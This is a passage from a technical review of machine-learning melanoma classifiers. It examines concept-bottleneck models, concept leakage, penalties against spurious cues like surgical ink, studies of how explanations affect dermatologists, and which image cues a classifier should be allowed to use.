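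| Dermoscopic structures | Searches for smooth areas, round spots, branching lines and straight lines | Combines dots and globules, so the maximum is 4 instead of 5 |

A mole with three shades of brown could score 3 for colour instead of 2. The highest possible total is 7.9 instead of 8.9, so the clinical cut-offs of 4.75 and 5.45 do not apply.

The researchers trained three standard classifiers on these scores. The most accurate was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores into a probability. It classified 59.5% of the test images correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A small convolutional network trained on the photographs classified 78.5% correctly. It also detected 86.5% of the malignant lesions, compared with 62% for the logistic regression. The two test sets seem to have been different selections of about 200 images, but a 19-point gap in accuracy is unlikely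 to be due to chance.

The paper attributes this result to the information lost when a whole image becomes five numbers: the four item scores and the TDS. The TDS adds no information, because it is a weighted sum of the other four. Crude scoring could be just as responsible. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody scored the same images by hand.

Another result suggests that the training had problems. An EfficientNet pretrained on everyday photographs reached only 51.5% and detected 4% of the malignant lesions. The paper concludes that such networks transfer poorly to skin images, but Lucieri and colleagues got good results from a network pretrained in the same way. The 19-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much using clinical features lowers performance in general.

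Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, found almost no gap in performance between a logistic regression on ten computed features and a ResNet-50. They used smartphone photographs of 1,179 lesions from Brazil. The features included the asymmetry and compactness of the outline, several measures of colour, and the number of pixels with the bluish tint of a veil. The logistic regression's AUC for skin cancer was 0.745 in women and 0.727 in men, compared with 0.716 and 0.758 for the ResNet-50.

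Pedersen and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly. They trained the network only briefly, without tuning it, and tested it on two of the five test sets. Few of the cancers were melanomas. Smartphone photographs also show little of the fine structure that a dermatoscope reveals, so the network had less to gain from seeing the whole image.

A classifier that receives only computed scores must base its result on them. Surgical ink can affect the result only by changing a score, for example by raising the colour count. But the classifier may ignore some scores, since a logistic regression can give asymmetry a weight of zero. Only a fixed formula such as the TDS guarantees that every item counts, and even then the "asymmetry" score may measure only the outline.

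The same kind of software can also just report cues. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Defresne, Coutier and colleagues display a lesion's symmetry axes, border and colours beside a neural network's diagnosis. Malignant lesions tended to have fewer symmetry axes and more colours, so the display may help a doctor. But the network never receives these measurements, so they do not explain its diagnosis.

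### Concept models

A concept model has two parts. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), they are

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted criteria and ŷ is the predicted diagnosis. The network g learns to predict the criteria from labelled examples. f can be a fixed rule, such as the scoring system of the 7-point checklist, or the model can learn it from data. Since f receives only ĉ, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the predicted criteria.

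Most concept models for moles use the 7-point collection, which Lucieri and colleagues also used. It contains 1,011 lesions from a teaching atlas. The standard split has 413 cases for training, 203 for tuning and 395 for testing. Some criteria are rare. Only 71 lesions have irregular blood vessels, and about 30 of those are in the training set.

Recent models predict the criteria fairly well on average. Rahman and colleagues trained two for their audit, with average AUCs of 0.822 and 0.849. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports 0.910. But Rahman and colleagues counted both typical and atypical networks as "present" when calculating their AUCs. A model could therefore score well by detecting networks without being able to do the hardest part of the task, telling which are abnormal.

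#### What a strict concept model costs

Defresne and colleagues built a strict version from a network trained on 104,000 images. They kept its main layers unchanged and used the atlas to train a separate output for each of the seven signs. The diagnosis then came from the fixed 7-point score, with 3 points or more counting as malignant. This model classified 76.8% of the atlas's test lesions correctly as benign or malignant, compared with 85.2% for the original network.

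Much of that loss probably came from the model misreading signs. On average, it read a sign correctly only three-quarters of the time, and its total score was off by 1.4 points, almost half the cut-off. The checklist itself is unlikely to be the problem, because the 7-point scores supplied with the atlas separate the atlas's melanomas from its other lesions well.

The signs were surprisingly hard to predict, given that a test of the original network had suggested it used all seven. Taking a small step inside the network in the direction for each sign, much as Janizek and colleagues did, raised the melanoma score for nearly every image. But the signs are more common in melanomas, so the direction for "blue-white veil", for example, may largely be a direction for melanoma.

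Better labels may reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with the features that justified each diagnosis and marked where those features appeared. The resulting model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, such as thick network lines or black dots near the edge. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 trained without the annotations. With about 200 test images, each figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 points, so the model could still be slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50.

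The annotations also concentrated the network's heat maps more inside the lesion. Average brightness there was 35.9 times that outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. This makes it less likely that the model relied on rulers or ink beside the mole, but it doesn't show which features inside the lesion mattered.

#### Leakage

A model's scores for the named criteria can carry information about other features of the image, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that 100 melanomas and 100 naevi all lack a blue-white veil. The correct label is "absent" for every lesion, so the label cannot distinguish melanomas from naevi. But suppose the model gives 80 of the melanomas and 20 of the naevi a 0.3 probability of having a veil, and gives the rest 0.1. All 200 predictions are correct when rounded to yes or no, yet the unrounded probabilities separate the melanomas from the naevi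 with an AUC of 0.80. The second part of the model can use that difference, which might come from an atypical network or from ink.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this formally. A criterion leaks information about the diagnosis when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true label for the criterion, Ĉ is the model's prediction and Y is the diagnosis. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A prediction for one criterion can also leak information about other criteria.

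Leakage can occur even when the criteria are predicted accurately, as the example shows and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) emphasises. That paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true criteria and another on the predicted ones. If the second diagnoses better, the extra information must have leaked.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, in which the researchers retrain a model after shuffling the criteria labels among the images. The labels then have nothing to do with the images, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. In tests on everyday images, one established type of concept model leaked strongly because its second part used unrounded scores, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. The test would also suit the 7-point atlas.

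A model by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs*, shows how much can depend on unrounded scores. It uses a dermoscopic image and an ordinary photograph of each lesion, predicts a probability ĉⱼ for each of the seven criteria, and combines them with learned weights wⱼ:

ŷ = σ(Σ wⱼĉⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This model had an AUC of 0.89 for melanoma on the atlas's test cases. When Wang and colleagues applied the checklist's own points to the same predicted criteria, the AUC was 0.72.

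The new weights are unlikely to explain most of that difference, because they are 1.35 to 1.47 for the major criteria and 0.92 to 0.97 for the minor ones, not far from the checklist's 2 and 1. A more likely reason is that the model uses probabilities where the checklist uses yes or no. Some of the benefit is legitimate, because a 90% chance of a veil is stronger evidence than a 55% chance. But training also rewarded any change to the predicted criteria that improved the diagnosis, which encourages leakage. The published results do not show how much each contributed.

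(The formula also has a side effect. The weighted average lies between 0 and 1, so σ turns it into a number between 0.50 and 0.73. This does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but the output can't be read as the probability of melanoma.)

One remedy is to round each criterion to yes or no before making the diagnosis. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach and warns that models which represent each criterion by a long list of numbers may leak more extra information than ordinary ones. Rounding limits this leakage, but the yes-or-no answers can still be distorted. When Defresne and colleagues trained their model only to identify the signs, it got 75.9% of signs and 72.8% of diagnoses right. When they also trained it to get the total score right, sign accuracy fell to 74.4% but diagnostic accuracy rose to 76.8%.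 Some of the wrong signs apparently helped to make the total right.

A concept model computes its diagnosis only from outputs named after clinical features, but those outputs don't necessarily detect the features. An output called "atypical network" could respond to ink if ink and atypical networks often appear together in the training images.

### Joint training

Joint training drops the requirement that the diagnosis depend on the criteria. The network first computes a set of shared features, then uses them to predict the criteria and, separately, the diagnosis. Training minimises

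diagnosis error + λ × criteria error

where λ sets how much the criteria matter. This encourages the network to learn features that help to recognise a veil or an atypical network. The diagnosis can still ignore them.

Kawahara and colleagues, who prepared the 7-point atlas for machine learning, trained the network that later work usually uses as a benchmark. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.863 for melanoma and averaged 0.81 for the seven criteria. Wang and colleagues also tested the stricter arrangement, in which the diagnosis is derived from the criteria, in a simpler version of their own model. The AUC for melanoma was 0.832, compared with 0.778 when the model predicted the criteria and the diagnosis separately. A restriction can thus improve accuracy when there are only 413 training cases, perhaps because it leaves the network fewer misleading patterns to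 learn, although leakage could also have helped.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues explain that their earlier model did not generalise well because it could learn only from annotated images. They added an output for the diagnosis and trained it on unannotated images as well. The new model's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same source as the training data, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On images from other sources, the two were practically equal, at 76.9% and 77.1%. The extra output made the model more useful, but it also seems to let the model reach a diagnosis without using the named criteria.

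#### ABCD labels without dermatologists

Joint training needs labels for the criteria, and some researchers generate them with software. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification*, published in October 2025, trains a ResNet-50 to predict seven diagnoses and four ABCD scores on HAM10000. The model classified 89% of images correctly and detected 76% of the melanomas, with an AUC of 0.96 for melanoma.

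Software assigned the ABCD scores, not dermatologists. The images have no scale, so the software computed the diameter by assuming that an average naevus 30 pixels wide measures about 5 mm. Half of the border score depends on how blurred the edge is, and a more blurred edge scores higher, whereas the dermoscopic ABCD rule gives points for an abrupt edge. The network learned to reproduce the scores for asymmetry, colour and diameter, but not for border.

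The paper suggests setting the weight of the ABCD scores to zero to see what they contribute, but reports no such comparison. The 89% therefore does not show whether predicting the scores improved, worsened or did not affect the diagnosis.

#### Offering a cue is not enough

Somfai, Baffy and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing false negative rate in melanoma detection*, supplied the cues as inputs instead of outputs. They trained four networks to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019 images and a fifth to detect blue-white veils in images from the 7-point atlas. Each network used a different version of the image, and a small additional network combined their features. The researchers then left out one input at a time.

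| Input | AUC for melanoma on its own | AUC of the combination without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| Centre of the lesion, at full resolution | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| Strip along the border | 0.855 | 0.947 |
| Map of colour asymmetry | 0.844 | 0.948 |
| Blue-white veil detector | 0.647 | 0.947 |

The combination of all five inputs had an AUC of 0.948. Leaving out the asymmetry map or the veil detector made no measurable difference. Both carried information about melanoma, but the other inputs presumably contained it already. Giving a classifier a clinical cue therefore does not ensure that its diagnosis depends on that cue.

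The asymmetry map shows the difference in colour between each part of the lesion and its mirror image. It captures some texture as well as pattern asymmetry, because the individual lines of an evenly spread network rarely coincide with their mirror images.

*SketchXplain* starts with a concept model, then adjusts the lines of a sketch until they match both the photograph and the name of the predicted diagnosis. It does not try to change which cues the classifier uses. A sketch matched to the diagnosis in this way could emphasise a typical sign of melanoma that had little effect on the prediction. The paper acknowledges that the sketches are plausible rationalisations, not a record of the classifier's internal workings.

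### Penalising the use of forbidden regions

Rather than specify the right cues, developers can specify some wrong ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, did this for the coloured patches, which appear beside about half of the benign lesions in their ISIC images. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × |β(patch) − 0|

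The number β(patch) is the patch's contribution to the network's output. A method called contextual decomposition calculates it by tracing the patch's pixels through the network, layer by layer, and separating their effect from that of everything else. The target is zero, meaning that the patch should contribute nothing. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching that target, at the expense of accuracy.

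Rieger and colleagues trained on images of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions, after setting some aside for testing. They compared their penalty with an older one based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They also tried training without the images that contained patches. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the network detects with the share of its malignant diagnoses that are correct.

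| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Images with patches removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Older gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| New penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The new penalty improved every measure, but only slightly. Removing the images with patches achieved about half the improvement on patch-free test images, with much less effort. The older penalty did badly, perhaps partly because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to train with small batches.

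All four networks, even the one trained without images of patches, had a higher AUC when the test included images with patches. The children's naevi in those photographs may be easy to recognise as benign, in which case the patch was only part of the reason for the high scores.

The penalty also requires someone to find the forbidden regions. Rieger and colleagues used software that looked for areas unlike "the typical caucasian skin tone", so it might mark healthy darker skin as a patch.

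*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reported a less favourable result for the penalty. It used the same images but measured accuracy separately for malignant lesions, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. The penalty did worse than expected, which the paper suggests may be because it used a different measure and network. The paper also notes that marking the patches does not identify every accidental cue in the images.

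An explanation penalty discourages a network from using a marked region but does not make it use any clinical cue. A network that stops using patches could rely on dark corners or the type of camera instead. The method is also hard to adapt to a cue such as asymmetry, which has no specific region to mark.

Rieger and colleagues used their penalty to make a classifier favour shape in images of handwritten digits whose colours were misleading. They penalised the contribution of individual pixels, so that only combinations of pixels could affect the answer. In images of moles, the same penalty could suppress colour, which dermatologists use.

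### How the explanations affect dermatologists

Even if naming the criteria does not make a classifier more accurate, it might help doctors use it well. Chanda and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images of melanomas and naevi in three phases. They worked first without AI, then with the concept model's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations, which named the criteria and outlined them on the image. Because the same model made the diagnoses in the last two phases, comparing those phases measures the effect of seeing explanations, not of training a model on clinical criteria.

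| | Without AI | With diagnoses | With diagnoses and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnoses clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding explanations raised it by a further 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations. They may also have accepted more of its mistakes, but the plausible range, from 1 point fewer to 11 points more, is too wide to tell.

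The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI both rose significantly, by 12% and 18% according to the paper. However, the average ratings rose by only about 3.5% each. The published figures are apparently averages of the percentage change in each individual rating, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

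Greater trust is useful only if clinicians place it in the right diagnoses. In the explanation phase, the AI also showed how certain it was, but the clinicians trusted its uncertain and confident diagnoses about equally (6.96 for uncertain, 6.95 for confident). Trust was very weakly related to how closely the AI's reasons matched the clinician's own. The AI's reasons overlapped little with a typical clinician's, but two clinicians' reasons overlapped about as little with each other.

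The 2025 study did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with only the AI's diagnoses and then with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze paused more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

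The dermatologists had already seen the same images in the first phase, so they may have improved because of the second look rather than the explanations. To separate the two effects, researchers could give half of the dermatologists a second look with the diagnoses alone. A further group could receive explanations that name the wrong criteria. If this group's confidence rose as much as it did with correct explanations, the explanations would be making doctors more confident without helping them judge whether the AI was right.

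## Which cues a classifier should be allowed to rely on

Developers have to decide which cues to allow before choosing how to restrict a classifier to them. The strictest policy requires the diagnosis to follow from clinical cues, namely asymmetry, colours and dermoscopic structures, as in a concept model. A looser policy permits any cue that belongs to the lesion or the patient, even if dermatologists have no name for it. The loosest forbids only accidental cues, such as ink and coloured patches.

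A policy that permits only lesion and patient cues differs from one that forbids only accidental cues when nobody knows where a cue comes from. For example, a network might respond to a faint pattern that could be due to the skin, the lens or the lighting. Under the first policy, developers have to trace the pattern to the lesion or patient before relying on it, while under the second they can use it until somebody shows that it is accidental. The table shows whether a classifier could use each cue under each policy.

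| Cue | Require clinical cues | Permit lesion and patient cues | Forbid only accidental cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sun damage in the surrounding skin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electrical resistance of the lesion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faint pattern of unknown origin | No | Not yet | Yes, for now |
| Surgical ink | No | No | No |

### The argument for requiring clinical cues

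The case for the strictest policy is that clinical cues track the disease and stay stable from clinic to clinic, and that clinicians can check them. A classifier that uses them should therefore be safer than one that picks its own cues.

Clinical cues are associated with melanoma, and many of the associations can be explained by what is visible under the microscope. A blue-white veil, for example, lies over sheets of heavily pigmented cells. But the associations are weak. In the readings that Carrera and colleagues collected, a veil multiplied the odds of melanoma by only 1.9, and in another study just over half of very small melanomas were asymmetrical. An association with melanoma is a reason to let a classifier use a cue, but restricting it to clinical cues also assumes that other cues add little. The patient's age is a clear counterexample. Among symmetrical Spitz-like lesions, age separated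 melanomas from naevi far better than the starburst pattern did.

The biology behind the cues is the same in every clinic, but the photographs differ, and so do the people who label them. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues came close to testing whether clinical cues protect a classifier from such differences. Their model had learned dermatologists' criteria and beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on images like those it was trained on, but the advantage disappeared on images from other sources. (The model could bypass the criteria, so a strict concept model might hold up better.)

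Clinicians can check some of what a classifier reports. If it outlines an "atypical network" and the outlined area contains only ink, the doctor can dismiss the report. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Even experts often disagree on whether a network is broadened, so a doctor who disagrees with the classifier may have a different standard. A doctor also can't see leakage by looking at the mole. In the 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, seeing the AI's reasons did not make clinicians better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses.

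A classifier limited to clinical cues may miss the same melanomas as the doctor, who already looks for asymmetry, blue-white veils and atypical networks. Safety depends on which melanomas both miss, so limiting a classifier to these cues would not necessarily make it safer, even if they were accurate, stable and easy to check.

### When the doctor and the classifier make the same mistakes

Suppose a doctor and a classifier each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a clinic refers the patient if either one flags a mole as suspicious. These figures are realistic. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies that collected data from patients as they came in. Average sensitivity and specificity were 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists, and 80.9% and 75.6% for AI. Most of the studies had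 a high risk of bias, mainly because doctors had preselected suspicious lesions.

If the errors are independent, 4% of melanomas (0.2 × 0.2) are missed by both the doctor and the classifier, and 64% of naevi (0.8 × 0.8) are cleared by both. If the two err on exactly the same lesions, the pair has the same 80% sensitivity and specificity as the doctor alone. The table applies these rates to 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas.

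| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of melanomas missed | 4% | 20% |
| Specificity | 64% | 80% |
| Melanomas missed (of 20) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Naevi referred (of 980) | 353 | 196 |

Independent errors lead to 3.2 fewer missed melanomas and 157 more unnecessary referrals, or 49 unnecessary referrals for each extra melanoma caught. This is worthwhile only if missing a melanoma is at least 49 times as bad as referring a naevus. A doctor working alone could also catch more melanomas by referring more moles, so the lower miss rate does not by itself prove that the classifier helps.

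The benefit of independent errors is clearer when the clinic keeps the two opinions separate. A flag from either reader multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4, and a clearance divides them by 4. If their errors are independent, a mole that both flag has a 25% chance of being a melanoma, one that neither flags has about a 0.1% chance, and one on which they disagree stays at 2%. The clinic could remove the moles that both flag and monitor the disputed ones. If the readers make identical errors, they never disagree, and the chance of melanoma is 7.5% for flagged moles and 0.5% for the rest.

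Real errors lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the two readers' errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the pair misses a fraction 0.04 + 0.16ρ of the melanomas and has a specificity of 0.64 + 0.16ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 12% of the melanomas.

Requiring a classifier to use clinical cues probably makes its errors more correlated with doctors' errors. A doctor who trusts the Menzies method would judge a melanoma with a symmetrical pattern to be benign, and so would a classifier built on that method. But using different cues does not ensure independent errors, because some photographs may not contain enough information for any doctor or classifier to make the right diagnosis.

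Different errors also don't help if the classifier adds no information. Flagging half of all moles by coin toss would produce errors independent of the doctor's. If a mole were treated as suspicious when either the doctor or the coin toss flagged it, only 10% of melanomas would be missed, but specificity would be 40%, and the toss would not change the probability that any given mole was a melanoma. A classifier that relied on ink would be little better in a clinic where nurses mark every mole.

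#### Evidence on combining doctors and AI

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that doctors and networks make partly different errors. Single readers chose the correct diagnosis from seven options 64.8% of the time. Simulated groups of three to five readers, using their most common answer, reached 73.7%, and a network reached 76.9%. Averaging the group's and the network's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%. Averaging could not have helped if the readers and the network had made the same errors on the same images.

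This advantage can disappear once doctors see the AI's answer. In another part of the study, 155 readers diagnosed images before and after seeing the network's probabilities, and their accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points. The researchers then rearranged the probabilities on some images so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Accuracy instead fell by a median of 6.3 points, and readers at every level of experience were susceptible. Doctors should therefore record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, to keep the two independent. If a clinic refers patients whenever either the doctor or the AI raises a concern, it should use that first opinion.

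Two AI models can also make the same errors. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 biopsied lesions. Each correctly diagnosed about 42%, compared with 62% for a 2015 network design further trained on skin images. Both general-purpose models mistook a melanoma on an ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis and recommended discharge, so checking one against the other would not have caught the error. The older network recognised the melanoma.

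### Physicians against PanDerm

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, JAMA Dermatology, June 2026) compared 652 physicians with three classifiers that had learned their own cues. The 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and atypical lesions, and the physicians completed 1,092 tests of 100 cases each. The classifiers were an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, Yan and colleagues' foundation model. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used ordinary photographs and information about the patient.

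| | Correct diagnosis out of nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient information | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

The image-only version of PanDerm did better than physicians with less than three years' experience and about as well as those with three to ten. *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024), the preprint that introduced PanDerm, reported that the model outperformed clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma. Both results can be right because detecting early melanoma is a narrower task.

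The ranking changed when the question was only whether a lesion was malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for image-only PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians. PanDerm correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians, but the most experienced physicians detected the largest share of malignant ones. Some of this difference must come from doctors being more cautious, but not all of it, because PanDerm also had a higher AUC, a measure that does not depend on a cut-off (0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' pooled judgement).

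A classifier that is good at identifying benign lesions could complement experts who are good at detecting cancers. These averages do not show how much it would help, because that depends on how many malignant lesions both the classifier and the experts missed. The comparison also measured only accuracy, so it cannot show whether PanDerm would have done better or worse if limited to clinical criteria.

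Adding photographs and patient information made PanDerm perform worse, although doctors rely on both. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) suggests that the ordinary photographs in the test were taken from further away and showed more complex scenes than those used in training. A cue can therefore be a real feature of the patient and still mislead a classifier if it appears in a different form than in the training data. The malignant lesions that both versions of the model missed were often on the palms, soles or nails, which public training collections may under-represent.

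### The argument against requiring clinical cues

Critics of the strictest policy can argue that the clinical rules were simplified for novices and that some useful signals may not have names. If so, a classifier limited to the cues in those rules would discard information that could improve its diagnoses.

The description fits the 7-point checklist, which Pedersen and colleagues call a simplification of pattern analysis. But pattern analysis uses the same kinds of named structure as the rules, and more of them. If seven items are too few, that is a reason to give the classifier a longer list, which might still contain only named features. Using named criteria also doesn't always reduce accuracy much, as the results of the concept model trained on dermatologists' annotations showed.

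Lucieri and colleagues cite research arguing that image collections can contain reliable features that people cannot perceive. Such features are hard to tell from accidental correlations, because both predict the diagnosis in the training images and a doctor may notice neither. Testing the classifier at other clinics can expose many accidental correlations, but not those that also occur there.

#### Teaching students a cue from a network

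People can also learn new cues from a network. Tschandl and colleagues knew networks were better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches on sun-damaged skin. To find out why, they made heat maps for the images in the network's training set and divided the average intensity outside each lesion by the average inside. The ratio averaged 0.48 for keratoses and 0.32 for other diagnoses, so the surrounding skin seemed to matter more for keratoses.

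The researchers suspected that the cue was chronic sun damage and that doctors missed it because they concentrated on the lesion. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, an article about the study, calls this habit visual entrenchment. The researchers gave medical students a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and asked them to diagnose 25 images. The students then learned to look for sun damage around the lesion and diagnosed the same images again. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

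No group repeated the test without learning the cue, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but probably not much. Almost all of the improvement came from the six of the 25 images that showed keratoses or very early cancers of the same type. Those six account for about 3.6 points of the 3.7-point rise in the overall score.

The experiment is better evidence that sun damage helps people make a diagnosis than that the network used it, because a heat map shows where a cue is without identifying it. Some of the test images came from a practice in Queensland whose patients typically have chronic sun damage. If that practice also supplied many of the keratoses in the training set, the network might have learned to recognise the practice rather than the sun damage. Even so, a rule requiring clinical cues could have kept the network from using the surrounding skin at all, and its heat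 maps would then not have led the researchers to look there.

### Age and skin colour

Age is a characteristic of the patient and is strongly related to melanoma, so there is a good case for letting a classifier use it. But the training images may misrepresent that relation. For example, the photographs of children with coloured patches show only benign lesions because they come from a study of naevi. A network could learn from them that a child's mole is always benign, although children do get melanoma in very rare cases.

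If a network infers age from the skin, doctors may also count age twice. Suppose a mole's appearance suggests a 30% chance of melanoma, but the patient's youth reduces the odds to a tenth. The correct probability is 4%, above the 2% threshold for removal used earlier. If the network has already made this adjustment and the doctor repeats it, the probability falls to 0.4%, and the doctor leaves the mole in place.

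A safer design would take age as a separate input, base its effect on population figures, and show the probability with and without it. Developers can also use age to limit who a device is for. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears handheld, AI-powered optical probe to evaluate lesions for skin cancer* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one such device, DermaSensor, for people aged 40 and over.

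Skin colour is a harder case because a classifier needs it to interpret the lesion. The ABCD rule, for example, defines white relative to the surrounding skin. A classifier can use skin colour as a reference in this way without using it as evidence for or against melanoma.

Using skin tone as evidence is riskier. Melanoma is less common in people with dark skin, so a lower estimated probability of melanoma may be correct on average. But a mole on dark skin would then need more suspicious features to reach the same threshold, and the classifier could miss a larger share of that group's melanomas. The training images may also contain too few melanomas on dark skin for a network to learn what they look like. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which a model was more accurate on skin types similar to those in its training images.

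Even measuring skin colour is difficult. The usual categories, Fitzpatrick skin types, originally described how white skin reacts to sunlight, and the two darkest types came later. In photographs, it is also hard to separate dark skin from poor lighting, a problem DeGrave and colleagues encountered.

More balanced training data may not remove every difference between groups. Pedersen and colleagues varied the share of women in their training data from none to all and found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex, but their network was still significantly more accurate for men than for women. They report no such difference for the logistic regression on named features, though they tested the regression more thoroughly than the network. Developers should therefore report sensitivity for each group, whatever the mix of groups in the training data.

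### Tests for admitting a cue

A reasonable policy would permit cues that belong to the lesion or the patient, including clinical cues, only if they pass four tests.

1. **Origin.** Change the photograph without changing the mole, for example by adding ink or shifting the tint. The classifier's answer should stay the same. Then change the cue itself. The answer should change by more than it does in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.
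2. **Contribution.** Train one classifier with the cue and another without it. The first should be better at diagnosing new lesions that pathologists have examined.
3. **Stability.** Repeat the comparison at clinics, and with dermatoscopes, that supplied no training images.
4. **Groups.** Check that using the cue does not lower sensitivity for patients of a particular age or skin colour, or for lesions on a particular part of the body.

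If the classifier is meant to give a second opinion, developers should also count how many melanomas it detects that doctors miss. No cue discussed here has passed all of these tests, so the verdicts in the table are provisional.

| Cue | Where it comes from | Evidence that it helps | Main threat to stability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | The lesion | Moderate | Framing, and disagreement over the edge | Admit alongside other cues |
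| Pattern asymmetry | The lesion | Good for human readers, unclear for networks | Small melanomas often lack it | Admit, but never let symmetry rule out melanoma |
| Texture of the pigment network | The lesion | Strong for experts, weak for mixed readers | Differences between dermatoscopes | Admit only with dermatoscopes that developers have tested |
| Colour | The lesion, the light and the camera | Strong | Changes in tint | Admit if the answer survives a change of tint |
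| Ink | The person who marked the skin | Only reflects existing suspicion | Marking habits | Exclude |

The outline is useful even at a new clinic, since the networks that Bolelli and colleagues trained on silhouettes did better than chance on the images from Modena. But networks given full images did better still, so the outline should not be the only cue.

For pattern asymmetry, researchers still need to run the editing test proposed earlier. Until they do, they can't tell whether a network that seems to use asymmetry is responding to the pattern or only to the outline.

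The texture of a pigment network passes the origin test in principle, because the lines come from pigment in the skin. But it is hard to measure, since both readers and software have had trouble telling atypical networks from typical ones.

Colour is a useful cue but is easily distorted. Both of Bolelli's networks did worse on the Modena images without colour, so it seems to help at a new clinic. Yet DeGrave and colleagues changed classifiers' answers just by making images pinker. Measuring the lesion's colours relative to the surrounding skin might help, although it would not correct every difference between cameras.

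Ink marks on the skin are the clearest example of a cue that a classifier should not use, even though they may predict melanoma in the training images. They do so because doctors mark lesions they already suspect, so a classifier that relied on ink would repeat the doctor's opinion while appearing to give an independent one. If the doctor's suspicion is useful, the clinic can record it directly.

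### Triage and diagnosis

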